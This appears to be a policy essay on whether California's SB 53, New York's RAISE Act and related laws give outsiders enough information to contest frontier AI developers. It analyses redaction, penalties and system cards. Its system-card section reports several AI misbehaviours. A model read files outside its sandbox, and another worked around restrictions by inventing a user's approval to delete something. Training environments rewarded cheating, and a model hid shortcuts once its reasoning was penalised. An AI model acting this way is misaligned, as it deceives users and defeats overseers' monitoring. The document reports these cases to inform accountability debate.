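# Whether mandated frontier AI transparency gives outsiders enough to contest developers

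## What an outsider needs in order to contest a developer

Frontier AI transparency laws require companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they assess and limit those models' most serious risks. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed their own, and the European Union's AI Act places similar duties on makers of general-purpose models. Before these laws, companies largely decided for themselves what to publish. California's legislature cited accountability and public trust among its reasons for ending that discretion.

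Whether publication brings accountability depends on what people outside the companies can do with the documents. An outsider here means anyone with no contractual or legal access to a developer's unpublished records, such as a citizen, a journalist, a campaign group or an independent researcher. Contesting a developer's conduct means making a reasoned objection to it in a setting where someone has to answer. The question is whether outsiders can use what the laws make public to raise objections that are right, and show why they are right.

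Suppose a company releases a new model and says it cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. A member of the public doubts this. She can question the model herself, but if it refuses, she learns something about its safeguards and very little about what it could do without them. To judge the claim, she would have to know how the company tested the model, whether the people in the tests were trained biologists or beginners, and how far they would have got with a search engine alone. She would also want to know what result would have stopped the release, and whether the company sold the same version it tested. The company has all these answers, and a government laboratory, a hired evaluator or a former employee may have some. Even with the full results, she would probably need a biologist to interpret them.

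### Basis, channel and forum

Political philosophy has a developed account of what it takes to challenge power in this way. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defended an old idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a person is free to the extent that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in her affairs. The standard example is a slave with a kindly master. Even if the master never mistreats him, the slave is unfree because the master could do so at any time. Limiting the master's power would remedy this, but more kindness would not. Pettit applied the idea to government and argued for a democracy in which citizens can systematically contest what officials decide. In *Freedom and Political Form*, a critical study of the theory, Axtmann (2019) reports that Pettit sees elections as giving the people collective, indirect authorship of the laws, and contestation as giving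 individuals limited editorship.

On this account, a decision is contestable only if there is a basis for objecting to it, a channel for the objection and a forum that must hear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism* explains what each requires. Decision-makers must give reasons that the public can examine and debate, so an agency that announces a result citing only its expertise does not provide a basis for objecting. The channel must be equally open to every person and group, and the forum must be impartial, something like a court of appeal.

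Transparency laws mainly affect the basis for a challenge. They can give the resident something to object to and some material to support her objection. Other rules determine whether an official has to read her letter or a judge has to hear her case, and even a perfect set of documents would be of limited use to her if nobody had to reply. Still, the basis comes first in practice, because an unsupported complaint is easy to dismiss in any forum. According to a lecture handout on democracy from Colorado State University (2025), freedom of information is a precondition of this form of control.

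The account is mainly about governments and is harder to apply to companies. Republican theorists do worry about private power too, and *Digital Domination* (2025) extends the worry to AI, arguing that states find it hard to hold multinational technology companies accountable and that even unexercised power can make people unfree. But companies ordinarily don't owe the public reasons as officials do. In *Contesting the Market*, Fuerstein points out that private property normally entitles owners to keep their records and motives secret, with only limited duties to explain themselves or hear objections. Fuerstein's main target is the market as a whole, which has no intentions and nobody in charge. A single developer is an easier case because it makes decisions and can change them, and a disclosure law can remove the remaining obstacle, its privacy.

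Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, apply Pettit's idea to AI companies and argue that outsiders need independent and alternative sources of information as well as company disclosures. They warn against arrangements that make firms the "sole narrators" of what their systems do. Part of their evidence comes from the archives of political advertisements that online platforms have kept since 2018. Research suggests that the contents of these archives influenced what journalists covered during elections. A company that chooses what to publish can steer criticism without lying. Cohen and Suzor also accept that some reliance on self-reporting is unavoidable. Financial auditors rely on a client's internal audit, and bank regulators rely on the banks' own models.

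### The terms in the laws

A few legal definitions determine which companies and dangers the documents cover. The definitions below come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later rounds of training. A *large frontier developer* is a company that develops such models and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies have the heaviest duties. The definitions leave out a small company with a dangerous model trained using less computation, and the legislature acknowledged that it may need further laws for such cases.

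Two kinds of document matter most. A *frontier AI framework* describes in general terms how a large frontier developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including what it tests for, which results it considers alarming, and how it responds to them. A *system card* is the developer's published account of one model's tests, risks and safeguards, often issued on the day of release. It is roughly a report on how the developer kept the commitments in its framework. California requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a developer can meet this requirement with a system card.

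*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must arise from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes danger from information that anyone could find in much the same form somewhere other than an AI model of this general kind.

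That exclusion matters to the resident. She may mean that the model will explain things about pathogens that she would rather nobody explained, while the company may mean that it explains nothing beyond the textbooks. Both can be right, in which case she accepts the company's facts but disagrees with where it drew the line.

### Four kinds of objection

An outsider can be unhappy with a developer in several ways, and they call for very different evidence.

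A *consistency objection* claims that a developer broke its own published commitments. It is the easiest to make because it needs only a document containing the commitment and another showing conduct that departs from it. If the company's framework promises a test by outside biologists before every release, and the company reports in its system card that it skipped the test this time, the resident has her case without knowing any biology. If the system card doesn't mention the test, she can reasonably ask about it but has no proof that it was skipped, since a summary can leave out a test that took place. The objection also requires a firm commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' frameworks against a list of criteria, marks down companies that write that they "may" or "aim to" share information with outside parties, wording that nobody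 can show a company has broken. The companies most open to consistency objections may therefore be the ones that made the clearest commitments, which would give companies a reason to make vaguer ones.

More often the doubt is about a fact. An *accuracy objection* is the objection that a developer's statement is false or misleading, and it needs an independent source of fact. The resident's original doubt is of this kind. Reading the company's own publications won't settle whether the model can help with a weapon, unless the company contradicts itself, and even a contradiction shows only that one of two statements is wrong. She needs evidence from an outside laboratory, a whistleblower, a court file, or an experiment on the public version of the model. To show a breach of California law, she needs still more, because the ban on materially false or misleading statements exempts those that a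 developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Whether the exemption applies can depend on what the company knew at the time, and the evidence for this is usually in its own files.

Suppose instead that the company did everything it promised and described it truthfully. The resident may still think it promised too little. This is an *adequacy objection*, a claim that a developer's commitments or safeguards are too weak even if it keeps them. For example, the company might hold a model back only if it gives a trained biologist substantial help, while she thinks that giving a beginner such help should be reason enough. She needs a detailed account of the company's threshold and an outside standard to measure it against. California law does not provide that standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis *SB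 53* (2025) that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further and would have banned the release of models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Researchers have supplied their own standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in effect argues at length that the frameworks are inadequate, and it scores them. Its highest score for sharing information with other companies and governments is 90%, which it gives to Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. It also finds that only three of the companies commit to continuing public disclosure of their risk assessments. An outsider can cite these scores, but a developer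 can answer that it rejects the criteria. The dispute is then about judgement, which more disclosure will clarify but may not settle.

A *purpose objection* is an objection to building or using a system on the proposed terms, whatever its safeguards. The resident might think that no private company should own a machine with expert knowledge of pathogens, however well the company secures it. Her argument rests largely on values, but it also depends on facts: what the system is for, who will use it, and who bears the risk. Documents about risk management are poorly suited to answering these questions. California does require developers to list a model's intended uses, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from lawful activity of the federal government, so someone who objects to a government use may find little about it in a risk assessment. Fuerstein draws a comparison with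 medicine, where a drug company that spends its research budget on sexual dysfunction and neglects malaria breaks no rule and so owes the public no explanation. Cohen and Suzor report that when AI companies do consult the public, they tend to ask about narrow features of a product and seldom about which problems to work on.

### Who receives the information

A law can require a developer to disclose information to the public, to a regulator or to a reviewer the developer has chosen, but only publication gives the information directly to outsiders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group that the state's governor convened, says that policy should consider who is best placed to use a piece of information. It concludes that disclosure to the public should often have priority, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first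 to notice harm from a technology, and governments are short of resources.

A regulator can receive more than the public can, because a company will share details in confidence that it would not publish for its competitors or for someone who wants to build a weapon. The resident then has to trust the regulator to read the file and act on it. Pettit's theory gives this arrangement some support. Axtmann, who criticizes the preference, quotes him as wanting citizens' complaints heard away from "the tumult of popular discussion". Girard (2015), in *Making democratic contestation possible*, argues the opposite, that the chance to contest policy lends it legitimacy only if citizens can also take part in a general public debate. A confidential report can supply the basis for contestation if a quiet expert forum is enough, but much of the evidence has to be public if the debate does. Girard's view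 seems stronger here, at least where a regulator has no duty to answer the people who write to it, because a confidential file then gives them neither evidence nor a reply.

Reviewers invited by a developer can see unpublished records and may have the expertise that the resident lacks. They could be the independent source that an accuracy objection needs, but practice at the start of 2026 fell far short of that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for rigorous outside audits, reports that most third-party assessments relied on public information and public products. When assessments did involve unpublished information, developers could substantially influence their timing, scope and publication. A favourable review on such terms is still evidence, but an outsider would want to know what the reviewer asked to see and did not get.

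### From voluntary policies to law

The laws grew out of a practice that the companies began themselves, and the main steps took about three years.

- 2023 and 2024: Leading developers publish safety policies of their own accord. In May 2024 a group of them sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges, at a summit in Seoul.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety measures and yearly independent audits, and then convenes the working group.
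- June 2025: The working group publishes its final report.
- August 2025: The European Union's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53. New York's bill is waiting for its governor's decision.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's bill, the RAISE Act, on the understanding that the legislature will amend it.
- January 2026: SB 53 comes into force.
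- Later in 2026: New York enacts the amendments, which bring its law into line with California's, and Illinois passes a law of its own. All three states now use the same definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer.

The change from voluntary to mandatory publication strengthens consistency objections most. A company could once drop a safety policy and face only some embarrassment, but a large frontier developer in California must now follow the framework it publishes. Accuracy objections gained less. According to the Assembly committee, amendments to SB 53 removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also took risk assessments of internally used models out of public view, so developers send only confidential summaries to the state.

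## What California's law makes public and what it withholds

SB 53 makes some documents public and gives others only to the state. The confidential documents go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. The table below follows the text of the act in AGORA.

| Document | Who produces it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | At all times, with a yearly review |
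| Changed framework and a justification | Large frontier developers | The public | Within 30 days of a material change |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
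| Anonymized report on incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature and governor | Yearly from January 2027 |

### The framework

A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework
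2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards in response to the results
4. reviewing the results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering
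8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

The statute requires developers to describe their "approaches", but it does not set thresholds, prescribe tests or define how safe a model has to be. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, though the section does not require it to hire any.

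In the act's findings, the legislature called for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective", because some developers' voluntary reports had been inconsistent or insufficient. The act makes reporting mandatory but sets no common format or scale, so readers may struggle to compare companies' frameworks.

The developer has a legal duty to comply with its framework, but how much that duty constrains it depends on what it wrote. Suppose one company writes that an outside laboratory will test every model before release, and that it will hold back any model that lets beginners complete a particular biology task. Another writes that it weighs a range of evidence and applies safeguards in proportion to the risk. Both have described an approach to thresholds. The resident who worries about biological weapons could catch the first company breaking its rule, but she would have trouble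 saying what would count as a breach by the second.

She might argue that the second framework is too vague to satisfy the statute at all, but it is hard to predict whether that argument would succeed. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed the level of detail in frameworks among California's open design choices.

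The resident also has to cite the right document. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its well-known safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, while the statute's definition starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries. If the resident caught Anthropic departing from the voluntary policy, she could publicly object that the company was being inconsistent, but she would not necessarily have found a breach of California law.

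### Changes to the framework

A developer may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, a term the statute doesn't define, the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025) reported that Anthropic, when it released its compliance plan, said that under the law companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That is probably true of whole frameworks, but a developer can still drop individual commitments within one without much notice.

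Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks and checked the changes against the companies' own accounts, where these existed. Eight of the revisions came with such an account, and they contained 392 material changes. The accounts gave no indication of 30% of these changes. For another 34%, they named the general kind of commitment involved but did not say what had changed. Companies did not fully announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

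One of Zhu's examples comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The company had a threshold for models that accelerate AI research, with a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example. A later version refers only to "historical rates", while the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

The study has weaknesses. AI models did much of the classification, no second person repeated it independently, and the classifiers often disagreed about whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part. Many of the documents are voluntary policies or date from before SB 53. The 30% figure is safer to rely on because it doesn't depend on the distinction between full and partial announcements. Zhu found no sign that the law had made companies' accounts more complete, but the comparison can't show much either way because it covers only three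 revisions from before January 2026 and five from after.

According to Zhu, a justification tells readers why a framework changed but can leave out what changed. A marked-up copy showing every edit would solve most of the problem, but SB 53 doesn't require one. Anthropic has published one for five of the seven revisions of its voluntary policy. The resident can compare versions herself if she has both, but the section doesn't expressly require developers to keep old versions online. Anthropic's compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and the company removed the first three from the website that hosts it. To show that Anthropic broke a commitment in force in March, the resident would need a copy that somebody saved in March.

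### The transparency report

The basic transparency report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

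In its summary, a developer could report that it tested a model for help with biological weapons and that the model stayed below its threshold, without publishing the questions, the scores or the number of participants. That may be enough for the resident to raise a consistency objection if the framework called for a different test, but an accuracy objection would require the omitted details.

The contact requirement is the part of the transparency report that comes closest to what Pettit would call a channel. It ensures the resident can send her objection, but the developer has no duty to answer.

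### What only the state receives

The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of four defined kinds of critical safety incident, as well as the summaries about internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 exempts the incident reports and summaries sent to the office, along with employees' whistleblower reports, from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request documents from state agencies.

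California's constitution requires the legislature to justify limits of this kind on public access. The legislature's stated reason is that the documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold a report about a weakness the developer has yet to fix, but a weaker one when the report is about an incident that ended years ago. The exemption covers both and has no end date.

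Members of the public can also file incident reports. The office "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public, so it can leave a public report unread.

From 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Readers may learn how many incidents there were and perhaps roughly what happened. They could use that to argue that incidents are becoming more common or that the law is too weak, but not to object to a named company. But if the office counted no incidents in a year when journalists had described one that seemed to qualify, the resident could reasonably ask whether the developer had reported it. The attorney general must produce a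 similar report on whistleblowers' disclosures.

### How redaction works

A developer may remove information from any document it publishes to comply with the section if the cut is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with another law. Trade secrets include any information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, which could describe much of what a company knows about its own tests. Necessity is a demanding standard, but the developer decides whether a cut meets it. The section does not require anyone else to approve the cut or read the missing text.

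The developer must then describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version. The statute doesn't define these words, but a natural reading is that the developer should say what kind of material is missing and which permitted reason applies. In a useful note, the developer might write that it removed two paragraphs on the design of a biology test to protect public safety.

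The developer has to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify" it. If naming the subject of a passage would help an attacker, the developer can withhold the subject too. That will sometimes be sensible, but a reader who sees only a vague note can't tell whether the developer had to be vague.

The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but it doesn't have to send a copy to anyone. The attorney general could presumably demand the information in an investigation or lawsuit, so the rule preserves evidence for the state. The rule gives the resident no right to see the information, and the developer may destroy it after five years.

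Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, shows how a redaction can be marked. The words "Appendix redacted" replace one entire appendix, including its title, and a footnote reads, "This redaction is for public safety considerations." By the standard of SB 53, the footnote gives a justification but almost no information about the character of the material. Readers can only guess at the subject, but it may be safeguards, because the appendix sits between one on levels of protection and one on the security of model weights.

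The resident can't claim that the missing appendix is false or that it shows a broken promise, but she can object that the description is too thin and that Anthropic could surely have named the general subject. Anthropic could reply that the subject is itself sensitive, and she would have no way to test that.

In the same report, Anthropic describes a rule that a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights. A footnote says the company removed some content there, again for public safety. This redaction leaves an outside reader slightly better off than the previous one, because she knows the topic and can ask a precise question. The missing words might only name a piece of software, in which case she has lost nothing important. But if they describe an exception to the rule, the published sentence makes the company look more secure than it is. Confirming such an exception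 might help a thief, so Anthropic would have a legitimate reason not to answer.

Developers appear to have marked few redactions since January 2026, and the clearest examples all come from Anthropic's risk reports. A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mentions five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of one report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut its account of an entire incident from another. Outsiders can make a well-supported objection only to this cut, using evidence that Anthropic itself published. Anthropic had given one of its AI models access to internal records and asked it to review the draft. The published review rated the incident among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave and argued that the company could have included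 a more abstract version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair.

Anthropic issues these reports under its voluntary policy and does not present them as SB 53 documents, so they show how a company redacts, but not how the statute's redaction clause works in practice. The policy is looser than the statute about the reasons for redaction, since its list is open-ended and includes any "confidential business information", but it is stricter about disclosure, since Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version. Anthropic warns that its justifications for redactions will often be "very high-level".

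### Leaving something out without a mark

The redaction rules apply only to information that a developer removes from a document. Since the statute requires summaries, a developer can leave most of the detail of a test out of the original document without marking a gap, giving a reason or keeping the missing material for five years. This gives companies a mild incentive to write less in the first place, because readers are more likely to question a marked redaction than a short summary that looks complete.

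In its February report, for example, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating scientific research was very low, and relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company did not ask for comment on specific redactions in that section, although the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence. Anthropic showed METR the survey questions privately. On the most important question, the lowest option covered every estimate below a 50% chance, so employees who thought the chance was 40% and employees who thought it was zero would have given the same answer. Readers who saw only the published result would not have known to object to the range of options.

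A company can also leave something out because it hasn't noticed it. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models, and about 133 million exchanges passed through without them. The February report, published during that period, did not mention the gap because the company had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August, after reviewing the exchanges and finding no clearly concerning misuse.

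Readers therefore have to take a good deal on trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for revealing alarming things it could have withheld, but on the condition that "we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

### False statements, penalties and who may sue

The law's main protection against misleading disclosure is a ban on materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large frontier developers, it also covers what they say about following their frameworks. The wording doesn't limit the ban to the required documents, so it seems to cover blog posts and interviews too.

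The good-faith exception covers only statements that were also reasonable, so a sincere but careless claim is still unlawful. Anthropic's missing filters show how hard it would be for an outsider to use the ban. In February the company rated the risk as very low, but in August it said the risk in February had been low rather than very low. The resident therefore has a developer's own admission that its published assessment was too favourable, which is unusual, but the admission would not be enough to show a violation. She would also need evidence about what Anthropic's staff knew in February and whether they should have looked at the contractors' platforms. Nothing in the published account suggests bad faith. The exception is still worthwhile, because a company that risked a fine for every correction would publish fewer of them.

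Under Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. The penalty depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For the smallest company that counts as large, with revenue just above $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Several violations would cost more, but the section doesn't specify how to count them. It also provides no penalty for smaller frontier developers, even though they too must publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements.

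Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A resident with proof that a company broke its framework can send it to the attorney general's office, but the office can decline to act. The resident may still be able to use other laws, because SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies in place.

### New York's RAISE Act

The text of New York's RAISE Act is now nearly identical to that of SB 53, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), but its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature's 2025 version banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, but amendments removed that ban. New Yorkers thereby lost the kind of legal standard they would need to argue that a developer's safety measures are inadequate.

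Some differences between the two laws favour New York's government. When Governor Hochul signed the New York act, she announced that developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would assess large developers and issue yearly reports. Officials in New York should therefore learn of incidents sooner. The public gets only the yearly reports, and their usefulness will depend on whether the office names companies in them.

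### Attempts to override the state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order generally cannot cancel a state law, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains that doing so would usually take an act of Congress. The state laws were still standing in November 2026, when Singer and colleagues described the federal government as working through the same questions and offered California's experience as evidence for a future federal policy.

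SB 53 overrides any California city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a resident can't turn to her city council for a rule requiring fuller disclosure.

Federal rules could also replace part of the state system without preempting state law. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident reporting rule that is about as strict as California's, or stricter, and developers can then choose to follow it instead, even if it doesn't require them to report to California. If they did, the state office could receive fewer incident reports to include in its yearly summary.

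## What a system card lets a reader check

California's law requires only summaries of a developer's risk assessments, but some developers publish far more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. It begins with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and AI systems that automate research. It then covers cyberattacks, harmful requests, and the models' alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends), welfare and general abilities.

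Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers Mythos, which has looser safeguards, only to vetted people and organizations. It kept this arrangement for the next version in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

### One claim, from threat to release

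Anthropic sets two thresholds for the danger that worries the resident. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can substitute for the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. Anthropic already treats its recent models as reaching CB-1, so the claim to examine is that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2.

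The company gave the model five kinds of automated test. For each, it had set a level above which it considers a result notable or concerning.

| Automated test | Threshold it informs | Level Anthropic set | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening by suppliers | CB-1 | All criteria for all 10 pathogens | All criteria for 1 pathogen |
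| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Better than three quarters of human participants | Exceeded |
| Predicting which virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a standard protein model | Exceeded |

In the RNA test, the model receives sequences with scores for an unnamed property and must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Dyno Therapeutics, the biotechnology company that supplied the task, had already given it to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. One of the model's eight attempts beat the best of them at prediction. Anthropic treats success on both CB-2 tests as necessary but not sufficient for reaching the threshold, since developing a weapon takes much more than designing a sequence.

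The company therefore relied heavily on tests with people. Specialists worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). No expert has yet given a model a 4. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

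In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Every team had biologists and people skilled at using language models, but only two had specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the special ­ists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

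That result points towards CB-2, because the threshold is about replacing scarce expertise. But the evidence is weak because there were only five teams, the specialists were not necessarily world leaders, and a plan for protecting crops is very different from a working weapon.

Anthropic decided that the model fell short because its testers had reported that it rarely had original ideas, tended to accept a user's framing of a problem, sometimes misreported findings from the literature, and presented guesses as firm figures. The company then released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, which are stricter than those on its weaker models.

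In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic called its CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5.1 is modestly more capable. The resident can't show from these documents that Anthropic misapplied its threshold, but she has good material for an adequacy objection. She can cite the company's own words to argue that the threshold is too high if a model can give attackers that much help without reaching it.

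### Claims that anyone can test

An outsider with enough money can repeat some of the system card's tests on the public model. Several of the tests of general ability come from third parties. For one of them, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Anthropic publishes the blocklist it used. It also publishes the questions it asked the model in interviews about the model's welfare. An outsider could ask Fable 5.1 the same questions but could not repeat the biological weapons tests.

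A security researcher could also check one claim about safeguards. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 is almost exactly as good at cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, because Fable's filters pass such requests to Opus 4.8. The researcher could run both models on the same published tasks. If Fable did much better, she would have evidence of a gap in the filters and could begin to contest the claim's accuracy.

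The same design frustrates anyone who asks about biology. Anthropic intentionally blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. When the filters on Fable 5.1 flag a biology question, Claude Opus 5 answers it instead. The resident might therefore get a fluent reply about a virus and learn nothing about the model she meant to test.

### Claims that need special access

Dyno could confirm the RNA scores because it holds the unpublished sequences and graded the model's answers. The biologists and chemists could confirm their own ratings. A laboratory with access to Mythos 5.1 could give it harmless research problems and see whether it shows the weaknesses Anthropic describes.

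Readers need more than the test questions to check a cybersecurity result. ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack, has a published description. But Anthropic ran it on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off, which members of the public can't do.

METR also tested the model before release, with ten business days of access that included the model's written reasoning. It looked at whether the model could automate AI research and concluded that it probably could not fully do so on projects lasting several weeks. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. It also said it did not set out to verify claims about any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The resident should therefore not read METR's statement as a general endorsement of the card, and the statement has no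 bearing on biology.

Outside testers catch some errors that nobody could spot from the published tables alone. Gray Swan, a company that tests models by attacking them, found an error in figures it had supplied for earlier system cards. Some results were labeled "without thinking", meaning that the model had answered without first reasoning at length, but the models had been reasoning. Anthropic corrected the settings for the new card.

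Another partner noticed that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during a test. Anthropic rated the incident minor and acknowledged that external evaluators, not its own tests, had caught this and other recent incidents.

### Claims that only the company can check

Anthropic monitors its models when its own staff use them, and it reports that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual outputs). In one case, the model needed a user's approval to delete something and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. The examples are specific and unflattering, which makes the account more believable. But the company gives only a rate, so a reader can't tell how many cases it found. An AI model also does much of the monitoring and may miss some cases.

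The finding that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace Anthropic's researchers is even harder to check. Anthropic bases this finding mainly on its experience of using the model every day. The company also relies on internal measures of how fast its research is moving, many of which it redacted from its August risk report.

Some of the most valuable information in this group is unfavorable to the developer. Anthropic discloses that about half of the environments used to train the model to operate a computer either rewarded cheating or left room for it. Some showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and so rewarded it for guessing one. The company has removed these environments from future training until it can improve them.

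Google made a similar disclosure in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in open discussion did not mean that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

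Outsiders could not have discovered this because it happened inside a training run, and anyone reading the model's reasoning would have found fewer mentions of shortcuts than before. The public knows about it only because Google chose to publish it, and cannot estimate how many similar episodes developers have not disclosed.

To give readers some assurance about what it leaves out, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the alignment section, as it did with its August risk report. The published review called the draft accurate and candid, but noted that two observations by outside partners appeared only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed the partners' permission to describe them. Anthropic chose the reviewer and wrote its instructions, so the review doesn't replace an independent check. Still, readers now know that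 the two observations exist and can ask Anthropic whether it has sought permission to publish them.

### Unpublished questions and changing methods

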